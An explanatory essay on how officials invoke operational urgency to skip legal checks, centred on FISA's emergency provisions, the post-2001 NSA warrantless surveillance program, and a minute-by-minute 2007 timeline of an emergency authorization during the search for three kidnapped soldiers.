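# Claims of operational urgency as a pretext for escaping legal oversight

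## What it means to say that a legal check is too slow

In most legal systems, an official who wants to tap a telephone, search a house or keep someone in custody must first get approval from someone outside the operation, usually a judge. Officials sometimes act without this approval and say there was no time to get it. For example, an FBI supervisor might learn at nine in the evening that a suspected bomber will make a call at three in the morning, on a phone he will then throw away. A court order will take a day and a half, so it seems to her that she must either miss the call or break the law.

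The argument that a legal check is too slow for the danger is a claim of operational urgency. Police officers make it about searches, and governments make it about wartime detention. The central American example is the warrantless surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized in the weeks after September 11, 2001. In 2026 the same argument came up in a dispute over the limits that AI developers place on military use of their models. The claim is sometimes true and sometimes a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real reason for the action. It can be hard to tell which, partly because people use "too slow" for several different complaints.

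### Warrants, probable cause and the FISA court

A warrant is a judge's written permission for a search or a seizure. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a judge to issue one only on "probable cause", backed by an oath. Probable cause means enough concrete evidence to give a reasonable person grounds for believing the claim. Nobody has fixed it as a percentage, but it requires more than reasonable suspicion, which lets a police officer briefly stop someone on the street, and much less than the proof required at trial.

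The evidence the government needs for a wiretap depends on the wiretap's purpose. In a criminal case, investigators must show probable cause that the target has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*. National security wiretaps inside the United States mostly come under the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, or FISA, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and is using the phone line or is about to. A terrorist group counts as a foreign power. The research service called the criminal standard more stringent. The difference is smaller for Americans, because an American becomes an "agent" only through conduct such as spying, sabotage or terrorism, most of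 which is criminal anyway.

Congress wrote FISA after a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that every president since Franklin Roosevelt had claimed and used a power to wiretap without a warrant. The targets included a congressman, journalists and a group protesting against the Vietnam War. Presidents justified the wiretaps on grounds of national security, and they alone decided whether national security required them.

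The FISA court is the secret court that grants or refuses surveillance orders under the act. The Chief Justice picks its judges from the federal trial courts, and they normally hear only the government's side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006*, Congress raised their number from seven to eleven in October 2001 and required at least three to live within 20 miles of Washington. Presumably this was to keep a judge close at hand.

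In an application to the court, a federal officer swears to the facts, and a senior national-security official certifies that the government is seeking foreign intelligence it cannot reasonably get by normal investigative techniques. The application must also explain how agents will limit what they keep about Americans and list earlier applications about the same people or places. The Attorney General must approve the application before a judge sees it.

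### Starting first and applying afterwards

Congress anticipated the supervisor's problem and allowed emergency authorizations, which let the government begin surveillance at once and apply to the court within a fixed time afterwards. Under the original *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, the Attorney General could give this authorization after reasonably determining that an emergency required surveillance before the government could obtain an order "with due diligence", and that the factual basis for an order existed. He or someone acting for him had to tell a judge at the time, and the full application had to reach that judge within 24 hours.

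The emergency route removes the wait but keeps the same evidence requirement. An Attorney General who thinks the facts fall short of probable cause may not use it, however little time there is.

If the judge refuses, or if no order follows for some other reason, the surveillance stops and the government cannot use the results in any court or agency proceeding. It also cannot use what it learned about Americans in other ways, except that the Attorney General may approve the use of information that points to a threat of death or serious injury, such as a warning about a bomb.

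The U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on H.R. 2883, the Intelligence Authorization Act* (December 6, 2001) said that FISA's 24-hour deadline for emergency applications was often "extremely difficult" to meet. Applications were long, and field offices had to check each statement of fact. The government also needed signatures from the Attorney General and usually the director of the FBI, who might be busy with the larger emergency that had produced the request. The report added that investigators in criminal cases had 48 hours for the same task, counted from the start of the interception, while the FISA deadline ran from the Attorney General's approval.

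The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2002*, which became law on December 28, 2001, extended FISA's 24-hour limit to 72 hours. The post-2001 program had begun before then, so a fair judgment of its first weeks has to use the 24-hour limit. On July 10, 2008, *Public Law 110–261* extended the limit again, to seven days. The *Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* of that bill by Rockefeller (2008), then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, gives the same figure, and the limit in FISA was still seven days in April 2024.

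The 24 hours, the 72 hours and the seven days are filing periods that all run after the listening has started. Before it starts, the delay is however long officials need to satisfy the Attorney General and inform a judge. The statute also lets the Deputy Attorney General decide, so officials don't have to reach one particular person. A longer filing period doesn't directly shorten that delay, but it may do so indirectly. An Attorney General who doubts that his lawyers can finish in a day has a reason to wait until the file is nearly complete, which would bring back much of the ordinary delay.

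Besides the emergency authorization, the law allows surveillance without a prior order in other situations. Since 1978 the president has been able to authorize surveillance without the court for 15 days after Congress declares war, and for up to a year on lines that only foreign governments use among themselves. If a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully monitoring abroad turns up inside the United States, a later amendment lets the agency keep listening for up to 72 hours when a gap would threaten someone's life or risk serious injury. These exceptions are narrow, but they show that Congress has returned to the problem of speed several times and addressed particular versions of it.

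### Comparing the window with the route

People who claim that a legal check was too slow are comparing two lengths of time, but they often mention only one.

The time window, W, runs from the moment an official learns that action is needed to the moment when action would come too late. The fastest lawful route, R, is the time the official needs to begin acting legally by the quickest way open to her, emergency authorization included. Time pressure can justify a bypass only if

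W < R, where R is the shortest of all the lawful routes.

In an example with invented numbers, the supervisor learns at nine that the call will come at three, so W is six hours. The ordinary route takes 36 hours: 14 for drafting, eight for the field office to check the facts, ten to collect the certification and signatures, and four for the judge. If she compares six hours with 36, she will conclude that the law has made her job impossible.

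The emergency route is much shorter. Suppose she needs 90 minutes to set out the facts for the Justice Department's lawyers, and they need an hour to reach the Attorney General and get a decision, then 15 minutes to tell a judge. Agents can lawfully start listening after two hours and 45 minutes, at a quarter to midnight, with more than three hours to spare.

The filing period gives lawyers time to finish the application after the Attorney General's decision. Suppose that in the same example they still need 33 hours. Under the 24-hour rule of 1978, they would file nine hours late, and the government would lose most legal uses of what it had heard. Under the 72-hour rule they would finish with 39 hours to spare, and under the seven-day rule the deadline would hardly matter.

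If the tip instead arrives at two in the morning, W is one hour, both routes fail, and the supervisor's claim is true. Under the doctrine of exigent circumstances, American courts excuse a missing warrant when there was no time to get one. That doctrine may not excuse her under FISA, because Congress made the statutory procedures the exclusive means for this kind of surveillance. The comparison therefore shows whether she can argue that there was no time, but not whether that argument would succeed.

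An official can make almost any claim of urgency look convincing by leaving out a lawful alternative. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, he cited the needs of wartime. As the Congressional Research Service noted, Congress had already considered and rejected a bill that would have authorized such a seizure, and other statutes offered ways to deal with the shortage. The Supreme Court struck down the order because the president lacked the power to issue it, so the case is no precedent for judging how long the alternatives would take. But it does show an official responding to a real problem by pleading necessity and passing over the lawful means.

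In a real case, the supervisor would not know that the call will come at three. She would have to estimate W from a tip. It is sensible to judge her by what she could reasonably have known at nine o'clock, and how much benefit of the doubt she deserves depends on how one weighs a missed attack against a needless intrusion.

The other difficulty is volume. A route that takes under three hours for one phone may take days for 200 phones if the same dozen lawyers have to prepare every request. R is then longer for requests at the back of the queue, and the agency has a genuine complaint, but it is about staffing, and more lawyers might shorten the delay.

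### Four situations that all get called urgent

Time pressure is real when, as in the case just described, there is less time to act than any lawful route would take and the official did nothing to cause the shortage. Such cases plainly occur, and the rest of the analysis does not assume otherwise.

When little time remains, urgency caused by an agency's own delay looks the same as any other urgency. Suppose the supervisor's office heard about the call on Monday, left the report in a tray, and opened it on Thursday evening with six hours to go. The pressure on Thursday is real, because the bomb is just as dangerous whether or not somebody was careless. But counting from Monday, the office had enough time even for the ordinary route. The phrase "with due diligence" in FISA's emergency provision seems to bear on this, since a diligent office would have had its order by Thursday. Congress did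 not specify there what follows when the government's own delay creates the emergency. A reasonable answer is to separate the decision to act on Thursday, which may be right, from the question of who should be held responsible for the three lost days. An agency that runs out of time in the same way every month has a weaker excuse each time, because it could have changed its procedures.

The hardest case to spot is one in which officials present an objection to the legal standard as an objection to delay. For example, a supervisor has a phone number and a hunch. She could reach the Attorney General within an hour, but he would have to tell her that the facts do not amount to probable cause. She may then say that the process is too slow for a fast-moving threat, and it will feel slow to her because she would need days of further investigation to meet the standard. One test is to imagine a judge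 in the next room who would rule within a minute of hearing the facts. If the supervisor would still rather avoid the judge, she is objecting to how much proof the law requires.

There are serious arguments that probable cause is too high a bar for preventing terrorism. But these are arguments for changing the standard, and legislators would want to weigh them differently from a request for more judges or a longer filing period. Public debate tends to mix objections to the standard with complaints about delay. In January 2006, the Congressional Research Service summarized one view as holding that wiretap procedures were "too cumbersome and slow" for the fight against terrorism. "Slow" refers to time, which can be measured, but "cumbersome" could refer to the hours, the paperwork, or the amount of proof required.

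In a false emergency, an official reports a deadline while knowing that there is no short window. For example, a supervisor might claim that time is running out when she knows the suspect will be using the same phone for the next three months. If she instead believed a reliable informant who said a call would come at three o'clock, and it never came, she made an honest mistake about the length of the window and did not fake an emergency.

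### Pretexts that are partly sincere

An official can have several reasons for skipping a legal check. A supervisor may fear an attack but also find the forms tedious and suspect, without quite admitting it, that a judge would turn her down. When she says there was no time, she believes it, but another reason may have decided the matter.

Officials occasionally acknowledge that a decision had both legal and political motives. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, examined why the Attorney General had certified the post-2001 program as lawful when no law required him to. Alberto Gonzales, who had been White House counsel and later became Attorney General, said that the National Security Agency was doing something new, and that both the agency and the private companies cooperating with it needed assurance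 that it was lawful. He added that for "purely political considerations" the approval would be useful if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program. He was explaining the certification, not a claim of urgency, so his answer is no evidence that anyone invented an emergency. It does show that an official act can have both legal and political motives.

One way to sort mixed motives is to ask what the official would have done if going to court had involved no delay. If she would have gone, delay was her real reason for not going. If she would still have avoided the court, her complaint about delay was a pretext, even if the delay sincerely annoyed her. This test breaks down when two motives are each strong enough on their own. An official who would have skipped the judge for lack of time alone, or for lack of evidence alone, has not lied by mentioning only the lack of time. Outsiders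 can rarely find out an official's motives, but they can often find out how much time she had and how long the lawful route would have taken. If the lawful route would have taken less time than she had, the time argument fails, whatever she believed.

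## The warrantless surveillance program and its defenders' case

On October 4, 2001, President Bush signed a secret order that let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, conduct surveillance inside the United States without going to the FISA court. The order cited an extraordinary emergency and ran for 30 days. Bush kept renewing it, with changes, for more than five years.

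When the post-2001 program became public in December 2005, officials said that the president had the legal power to order it and that FISA was too slow for the enemy the country was fighting. The speed argument has merit for some parts of the program but very little for others.

### From the attacks to the first order

The NSA first stretched its existing powers. On September 14 its director, General Michael Hayden, approved targeting foreign phone numbers linked to terrorists on lines between the United States and countries where terrorists were operating. Vice President Dick Cheney soon asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, whether the NSA could do more. Hayden said it could not without more authority, so Tenet asked what he would do if he had it.

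The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), a classified history, gives a detailed account of what followed. It became public only in June 2013, according to the ACLU's *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013). One of the agency's technical directors described a gap in coverage: the NSA looked outward from the border, the FBI looked for domestic threats, and nobody was watching for foreign threats entering the country. Hayden told the White House that the agency needed a court order to collect from a cable inside the country if either end of the communication was also there. He suggested that removing this requirement would make the agency faster and more agile.

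Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted the order. Hayden advised on technical matters, but nobody else at the NSA took part, not even its general counsel. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the order as lawful on the same day he was briefed on the program, according to the Inspectors General of the Justice Department, Defense Department, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009).

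John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department office that advises the president, had already written more general opinions on warrantless surveillance. His first opinion on the program itself dates from November 2, 2001, four weeks after it began. He wrote that the opinion had not gone through his office's usual review because of the secrecy and "the time pressures involved". Time pressure may have been a fair excuse for skipping that review in the autumn of 2001. But his second opinion, in October 2002, repeated the same basic analysis, and he was still the only lawyer in his office who knew about the program when he left in May 2003.

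### What the agency collected

The order covered the content and metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) of phone calls and Internet messages. For content, the first order required probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or was involved in international terrorism. Its wording allowed the NSA to intercept calls that began and ended inside the United States. Hayden said he told Addington that the agency would not intercept such calls, partly because he would want such strong evidence that he might as well go to the FISA court.

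The NSA Office of the Inspector General reported that by January 2007 the agency had targeted about 37,664 phone numbers and Internet addresses for content collection, 92 percent of which belonged to foreign targets. That is roughly 20 new numbers or addresses a day, one or two of them for targets in the United States. The agency also collected metadata in bulk, including the records of people not suspected of anything, so that analysts could trace a suspect's contacts. In 2006 it estimated that analysts would see about one in four million of the stored phone records.

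Bush signed 43 authorizations between October 4, 2001 and December 8, 2006, usually 30 to 60 days apart. Each included a finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. NSA staff at first assumed the operation would end soon. Once managers realized the renewals would continue, they began designing lasting procedures.

### Who knew, and how the public found out

Hayden needed White House approval to brief members of Congress, FISA judges or even his own agency's inspector general. The inspector general learned of the program only in August 2002. Four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees had their first briefing on October 25, 2001. The Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff up to January 2007, 17 of them before the press exposed the program. Hayden said nobody at these briefings ever suggested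 stopping the program.

The FISA court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of the program on January 31, 2002. Ashcroft told him the government was not asking the court to approve it. Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, was briefed that May, and for the next three and a half years she was the court's only sitting judge who knew about the program.

James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed the program in the *New York Times* on December 16, 2005. The Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) recorded that senior CIA officials had tried to delay the story and had joined other administration officials in meeting with an editor and a reporter from the paper. The day after publication, Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting international communications of people linked to al-Qaeda. Officials called this part of the program the Terrorist Surveillance Program.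 They did not mention the bulk metadata collection, and the Attorney General did not publicly acknowledge until August 2007 that the same presidential orders had covered other activities.

By the time of the *Times* story, part of the program had moved to the FISA court. Justice Department lawyers had challenged the program's legal basis in March 2004, and on July 14 Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of Internet metadata. The court approved the collection of telephone metadata on May 24, 2006, and the collection of content on January 10, 2007. The last presidential authorization expired on February 1, 2007.

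### The argument from speed

Alberto Gonzales, by then Attorney General, and Hayden, by then deputy director of national intelligence, defended the program to reporters on December 19, 2005. According to *Press Briefing by Attorney General Alberto Gonzales and General Michael Hayden* (Gonzales and Hayden, 2005), the NSA's operators had said that FISA did not always give them enough "speed and agility". Hayden said that Congress had built FISA "for persistence", meaning long coverage of known agents of a foreign power. If the target is an embassy, for example, the same people will probably be using the same phones next month, so a few weeks of paperwork does little harm.

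The program was instead meant to detect attacks before they happened. Analysts might start with only an unfamiliar number that a suspected terrorist had just called. They wanted to find out quickly whether it mattered and drop it if it did not, and Hayden said they reconsidered their targets within days or weeks. A long application makes less sense for a target that may soon prove worthless. Hayden also thought the program intruded less on privacy than a FISA wiretap because it covered only international calls, usually for a shorter time.

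Hayden (2006), in *Remarks by General Michael V. Hayden*, gave a fuller defense to the National Press Club on January 23. He described the program as "hot pursuit" of communications entering or leaving the country, a phrase that recalls police chasing a suspect through a door without stopping for a warrant. He said he had warned Congress in April 2000 that as soon as Osama bin Laden walked over the Niagara Falls bridge from Canada into New York, American law would protect him and the NSA would find it harder to monitor him. He said he had meant this as a stark hypothetical, but that 17 months later it had become a matter of life and death.

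He also tried to allay fears of a dragnet by saying that NSA professionals, not political appointees, chose the targets. He had asked the agency's three most senior and experienced lawyers about the program, and they told him it was lawful. In his judgment, the program would have detected some of the September 11 hijackers inside the United States if it had existed earlier. He acknowledged that its trigger was "quicker and a bit softer" than FISA's, which means the program required less evidence as well as less time.

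### Why the emergency provision did not satisfy them

Reporters at the December briefing asked how FISA could be too slow when it let the government start listening in an emergency and apply to the court within 72 hours. Gonzales answered that the government still had to meet standards. Hayden said that even emergency authorizations involved "looping paperwork around". In February 2006 he went further and said that the law ruled out hot pursuit even in an emergency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Official Defends Domestic Wiretap Program*.

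In his speech, Hayden asked his audience to imagine that in July 2001 the NSA had intercepted a call between Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, an al-Qaeda planner in Karachi, and the future hijacker Mohamed Atta in Laurel, Maryland. He was objecting to the phrase "domestic spying", but the example can also illustrate the emergency procedure. Suppose an analyst knows the Karachi phone belongs to al-Qaeda but has never seen the Maryland number before, and wants to listen to Atta's next call.

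According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's intelligence officers reviewed a request first, then its lawyers, then lawyers at the Justice Department. Each group had to agree that the request met the legal standard before passing it on. A senior Defense Department official, usually the secretary or the deputy secretary, also had to certify it. The Attorney General then had to satisfy himself that the FISA court would eventually approve it. Collection could begin, and the 72 hours start to run, only after all these steps. The process took a day or more on average, which the NSA considered too long, since Atta could have changed phones by then.

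The defenders were right that the emergency provision never allowed an analyst to listen first and look for probable cause later. The filing period was still 24 hours when the program began, but this mattered little to their argument, because they were complaining about the hours before anyone could listen. When Hayden (2006) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, he welcomed proposals to extend the filing period to seven days and to let the Attorney General delegate emergency approvals. Delegation would have addressed their complaint more directly, since it could shorten the wait for a signature.

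The program's defenders also made the law sound stricter than it was. According to the NSA's inspector general, the Attorney General had to be certain that the court would grant the order, but FISA required him only to determine reasonably that the factual basis for one existed. A cautious Attorney General might wait for certainty to avoid a refusal, but the law did not require him to. Before emergency surveillance began, FISA also required only his decision and notice to a judge. The executive branch had added most of the other reviews itself, and a president willing to set FISA aside could have ordered his departments to speed them up.

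Under the program, analysts who wanted to monitor the content of a phone or Internet address in the United States still had to assemble a file with a written analysis, supporting evidence and a checklist, and get a counterterrorism manager's approval. The main change was that they no longer needed approval from anyone outside the agency.

At the December briefing, one reporter asked why the NSA could not send its supervisors' records to a judge after the fact. Hayden called it a question of "efficiencies" and said that the president's authorization was more efficient and so protected the country better. He did not say that reviewing the records afterward would take too long, or mention that it would have required a new law because FISA required the Attorney General's approval first. His claim is weaker than saying that the lawful route would have missed the call. Most legal checks make an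 agency somewhat less efficient, and that alone does not show that the agency lacked the time to follow them.

### The number of targets

The defenders had a better argument about volume. The NSA believed that terrorists were too numerous, and changed their phone numbers and addresses too often, for a process that examined each one separately. Technology had made this worse, because so much Internet traffic now passed through the United States. The agency therefore needed a court order to collect a foreigner's email from an American webmail company, even if he was writing from Pakistan to someone in Yemen. Congress probably did not have such cases in mind in 1978.

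Events in 2007 support this argument. The FISA court's order of January 10 let NSA officials choose individual foreign numbers and addresses themselves, within limits set by the judge and subject to later review. That spring another judge, Roger Vinson, refused to renew the arrangement because FISA left findings of probable cause to the court. The government argued that it might lose intelligence while it waited for emergency authorizations. Vinson replied that Congress had struck a balance in FISA, and that the court had to apply it until Congress changed it. In May he approved a more traditional order. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI found that under its slower process the government could cover only a fraction of the foreign targets it wanted. In August Congress passed a law that let the NSA intercept foreigners abroad without these individual orders.

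The argument is much weaker for targets inside the United States. A department with enough lawyers could handle one or two new numbers or addresses a day, although requests presumably came in bursts and the first weeks must have been the busiest. In January 2007 the government agreed to put these targets under a traditional FISA order, and the judge approved the application the day after receiving it.

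The argument about speed is very weak for bulk metadata. Once the court had approved this collection, the government needed to renew each order only about every 90 days, regardless of how many people's calls it covered. Delays in approving individual targets therefore cannot explain why the NSA had gone without a court order. The obstacle was whether the law permitted bulk collection. In 1999 the Justice Department had told the agency that FISA did not allow even a plan to trace contacts through disguised American phone numbers. The successful application in 2004 used the statute in a novel way, and officials in 2001 had good reason to worry that a judge would reject it.

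### The legal theory

FISA forbids electronic surveillance "except as authorized by statute". Gonzales (2006), in *Statement of Alberto R. Gonzales*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Congress had passed such a statute in September 2001, when it authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. The resolution mentions neither surveillance nor detention, but in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Supreme Court accepted that it allowed the military to detain an American captured on the battlefield, because detention is a basic part of war. Gonzales argued that intercepting the enemy's messages is also a basic part of war, which presidents had done since George Washington read captured British mail. FISA's wartime exception lasts only 15 days, but Gonzales argued that Congress had expected to pass a special law within that time, and that the force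 resolution was that law. He also said that if FISA did prohibit the program, it might unconstitutionally limit the president's powers as commander in chief. The Justice Department had published a similar argument in a white paper on January 19, 2006, much of it from a secret memorandum of May 2004. Yoo's opinion of November 2001 had relied more directly on the president's powers and held that FISA could not restrict them.

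If this theory is correct, FISA's speed is legally irrelevant. When a reporter asked in December why the government did not go to the FISA court, Gonzales said first that the law did not require it to, and only then mentioned speed. In his February statement, he left it to military leaders to judge whether the program was necessary and referred the senators to Hayden's explanation. As Attorney General, Gonzales was the official who approved emergency surveillance, but in public he relied on the NSA for the claim that the emergency procedure was too slow.

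### Why they did not ask Congress

Critics replied that if FISA no longer worked, the president could have asked Congress to change it. Gonzales said the administration had discussed this with certain members of Congress, who advised that an amendment would be "difficult, if not impossible". He later added that the administration could not have obtained one without jeopardizing the program and "therefore, killing the program". The White House press secretary said these conversations took place in the weeks after September 11.

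In those same weeks, however, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president order foreign intelligence surveillance without a court. On September 20, 2001, the agency's general counsel wrote to Gonzales, then White House counsel, to ask whether the proposal had merit. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found no record of a reply and could not establish why officials dropped the idea. Anecdotal evidence suggested they feared a public debate would reveal the agency's sources and methods.

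This fear is plausible, because al-Qaeda would have learned roughly what to avoid from a bill allowing the NSA to intercept international calls on American cables. Congress publicly granted broader powers in 2007 and 2008, though only after the *Times* had revealed the program. But secrecy is a separate argument from speed, and it does not explain why the government did not bring individual targets to the FISA court, which works in secret and whose presiding judge knew about the program from January 2002.

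Congress could have provided more lawyers to handle applications, or let other officials approve emergency surveillance, without learning how the NSA collected its information. It lengthened the filing period in December 2001 without that information. The fear of disclosure also became a weaker excuse as the "temporary" program went on. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that several considerations favored starting the move to FISA before March 2004, including the program's effect on Americans' privacy and its unstable legal basis.

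## How long surveillance orders took and where the hours went

Defenders of the post-2001 program objected mainly to the hours that passed before surveillance could begin. Officials published few exact figures for this delay. The best evidence is a timeline, accurate to the minute, that the government released for a single emergency request in May 2007.

### The steps of an application

For an ordinary FISA application, an analyst or FBI agent gathered facts about the target and took them to supervisors. The application then went through the agency's lawyers and the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review before senior officials signed it and a judge saw it. Hayden told the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI that the process was slow because several agencies each did their own legal and policy reviews.

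The court could act quickly. In January 2007 it approved the order for the program's domestic targets in a day, and that May it granted a change to an existing order on the day the government asked. Both requests were important, so routine ones may have waited longer. But the NSA said that even emergency requests, which did not have to wait for a judge, took a day or more on average, so most of that delay must have arisen inside the executive branch.

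Mark Rasch, a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit, doubted that avoiding the court saved much time. Writing in 2006, when the details were still secret, he guessed in The Register's *Wiretapping, FISA, and the NSA* that NSA supervisors, NSA lawyers, the Justice Department, the White House and finally the president would all have to review each warrantless wiretap. In fact, an NSA manager's approval was enough. The program probably did save hours, mostly by removing reviews in other parts of the executive branch.

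Delay also depends on how many applications are already waiting. The length of the queue in September 2001 is hard to establish, but Congress heard that autumn that agencies were struggling to meet the 24-hour filing deadline. The workload then grew quickly, from a little more than 900 wiretaps approved by the court in 2001 to more than 2,000 in 2005, according to Justice Department figures reported by The Washington Times (2006).

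In July 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told Congress about a backlog that he said had put the country in greater danger. According to CBS News, a FISA judge's ruling that took effect on May 31 required warrants for conversations between two foreigners if the conversations traveled on a wire in the United States. This would have added many applications at once, so a backlog that summer is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how long the queue was in 2001.

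### Staff time and elapsed time

In an August 2007 interview published by Roberts (2007), in *Transcript*, McConnell said that preparing a request for one telephone number took "about 200 man hours". He said speakers of Urdu, Farsi and Arabic left their normal work to explain what they knew about a target and why it mattered. Someone then had to write this up, collect the signatures, and take the file to the Justice Department and the court. He did not say how the 200 hours divided among these steps.

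This figure measures staff time, the total hours that everyone spends on a task. The time window has to be compared with elapsed time, how long the task takes by the clock. One person working 40 hours a week would need five weeks to do 200 hours of work, while ten people sharing it evenly would need two and a half working days. In practice they couldn't all work at once, because a lawyer cannot check facts that an analyst has not yet gathered. An application that takes 200 staff hours might therefore be ready in a few days or in several weeks.

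Staff time can still cause delay by creating a queue. Suppose 50 people prepare applications, each working 40 hours a week. At 200 hours per application, they finish ten a week. If 12 new requests arrive every week, the queue grows by two a week, and after six months about 50 are waiting. A new request has about five weeks of work ahead of it. Managers can move an urgent request to the front, though, so a backlog is a better explanation for routine surveillance starting late than for an agency missing a deadline of a few hours.

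Critics used McConnell's figure of 200 hours per application to argue that the burden was affordable. The journalist Ryan Singel multiplied it by the 2,181 applications the government filed in 2006 to get 436,200 staff hours. Technology Liberation Front (2007), a technology policy blog, equated this to about 218 full-time employees, who would cost less than $50 million a year at $200,000 each. The blog added that even 20 times as many applications would cost about $1 billion, or roughly 2 percent of the intelligence budget. The ACLU repeated Singel's calculation and called McConnell's numbers greatly exaggerated.

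The calculation is rough because McConnell was talking about telephone numbers, and one application may cover several. He also said that there were thousands of foreign targets, and estimated that every additional thousand would occupy 100 full-time employees. Even with enough money, the government could not have found these employees quickly, since analysts who speak Urdu and understand a terrorist network take years to train. But the critics were right that a government can fix a staff shortage over several years, and the post-2001 program had been running for more than five years when the last presidential authorization expired.

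When the interviewer asked whether the government could get a warrant after the fact, McConnell replied that the issue was "volume and time". His figure of 200 hours supports his point about volume, but how agencies handled emergencies is more useful for judging his point about time.

### How often the government used the emergency route

Attorney General John Ashcroft testified on March 4, 2003 that the government had made more than 1,000 FISA applications in 2002, "including 170 emergency FISAs" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The War Against Terrorism*, 2003). Some news reports applied the figure to a longer period. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations* reported more than 170 emergency authorizations in the nearly 18 months since the September 11 attacks, compared with 47 by other attorneys general in the previous 20 years. Fox News' *Attorney General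 Gives FISA Court a Workout* also counted from the attacks but compared that period with the previous 23 years, which is about how long FISA had existed.

Emergency approvals rose sharply by any of these counts. Before the attacks, attorneys general approved about two emergency requests a year. If Ashcroft's testimony was exact, he approved about one every two days in 2002, and if the 170 covered 18 months, about one every three days. Emergency requests made up about a sixth of all applications in 2002.

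Several things changed at once, so the cause of the increase is uncertain. Ashcroft said that counterterrorism investigations had doubled in a year, but that alone cannot explain such a large rise. The longer filing period that Congress enacted in December 2001 may also have encouraged the Attorney General to approve requests early, and he may have been more willing to take risks after the attacks. The low number before 2001 could mean that emergencies were rare or that officials found the procedure too awkward to use.

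The rise shows that the emergency route was working while the NSA was avoiding it. The Attorney General was signing an emergency authorization every two or three days, so he was reachable and his lawyers knew the procedure.

The total number of emergency authorizations does not show that the route was fast enough. It counts a request that took 20 hours the same as one that took 20 minutes, and it leaves out requests that lawyers turned down and ones that analysts never made because they expected a refusal. The total also does not show that the emergency route could have handled the whole program. The NSA added nearly 600 phone numbers and Internet addresses inside the United States in an average year, more than three times the number of emergency authorizations in 2002. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one authorization may cover several numbers, but the Justice Department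 would probably have needed more lawyers.

### The search for three soldiers in May 2007

On May 12, 2007, insurgents attacked an American position south of Baghdad and captured three soldiers: Alex Jimenez, Joseph Anzack and Byron Fouty. Three days later, American officials spent most of a day getting permission for part of the surveillance they wanted. The kidnappers were in Iraq, but some of their communications passed through wires in the United States, so FISA applied.

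The case became the best-known example of the harm that FISA could do. The Associated Press' *OK to spy on kidnappers took 9 hours* (2007) reports that the administration used it in July 2007 to argue that the law was dangerously restrictive. Congress changed the law in August. The Village Voice's *Post Haste* quotes an unnamed congressional staff member who told the *New York Post* that the law had forced the intelligence agencies to abandon the soldiers.

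At a hearing on September 20, Representative Heather Wilson, a New Mexico Republican, asked McConnell how long the approval had taken. He said it took about 12 hours but that he would have to find the exact answer, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Hearing* (2008). Wilson then asked whether the government had been unable to listen for the 12 hours immediately after the attack, and McConnell incorrectly said it had.

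A week later his office sent Congress the timeline. Analysts had spent May 13 and 14 developing leads, and on May 14 the FISA court had granted the government's request to change an existing order for the search. The disputed delay came on May 15, when officials wanted to collect additional communications. *The case of the 10th Mountain Soldiers and FISA*, by the House Intelligence Committee's Democratic staff, reproduces the timeline with the staff's angry comments. The last column below gives the main cause of each stretch of time.

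| May 15 | What officials did | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:52 a.m. | Agencies met to discuss ways of collecting more intelligence | 52 minutes | Planning |
| 10:52 a.m. to 12:53 p.m. | The NSA told the Justice Department what it wanted, and its general counsel concluded that the request met the emergency requirements | 2 hours 1 minute | Statute |
| 12:53 to 5:15 p.m. | Lawyers and intelligence officials discussed legal and operational issues | 4 hours 22 minutes | Internal deliberation |
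| 5:15 to 5:30 p.m. | The Justice Department's FISA office received the formal request and began looking for someone to approve it | 15 minutes | Internal handling |
| 5:30 to 7:18 p.m. | The duty lawyer located and briefed Attorney General Gonzales, who approved the request | 1 hour 48 minutes | Statute and poor preparation |
| 7:18 to 7:38 p.m. | Officials passed on the approval and surveillance began | 20 minutes | Operations |

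The whole process took nine hours and 38 minutes, and none of it was spent waiting for a judge. McConnell's 200 hours cannot be used as a measure of elapsed time, because less than nine hours passed between the NSA's first notice to the Justice Department and the start of surveillance. To fit 200 staff hours into that time, about 23 people would have had to work without a break. Presumably much of the work could wait for the filing period.

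### The dispute over the afternoon

The longest delay came after the NSA's general counsel had agreed that the request met every requirement. The House Intelligence Committee staff wrote that collection could have started immediately at that point. They cited James Baker, the former head of the Justice Department's FISA office, who had testified that the government could approve a true emergency orally and within minutes. Silvestre Reyes, the committee's Democratic chairman, said officials only had to make a phone call.

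Dean Boyd, a Justice Department spokesman, told the Associated Press that the NSA lawyer's agreement had not settled the matter. He said the department wanted more information and had to resolve "novel legal questions" before going to the Attorney General.

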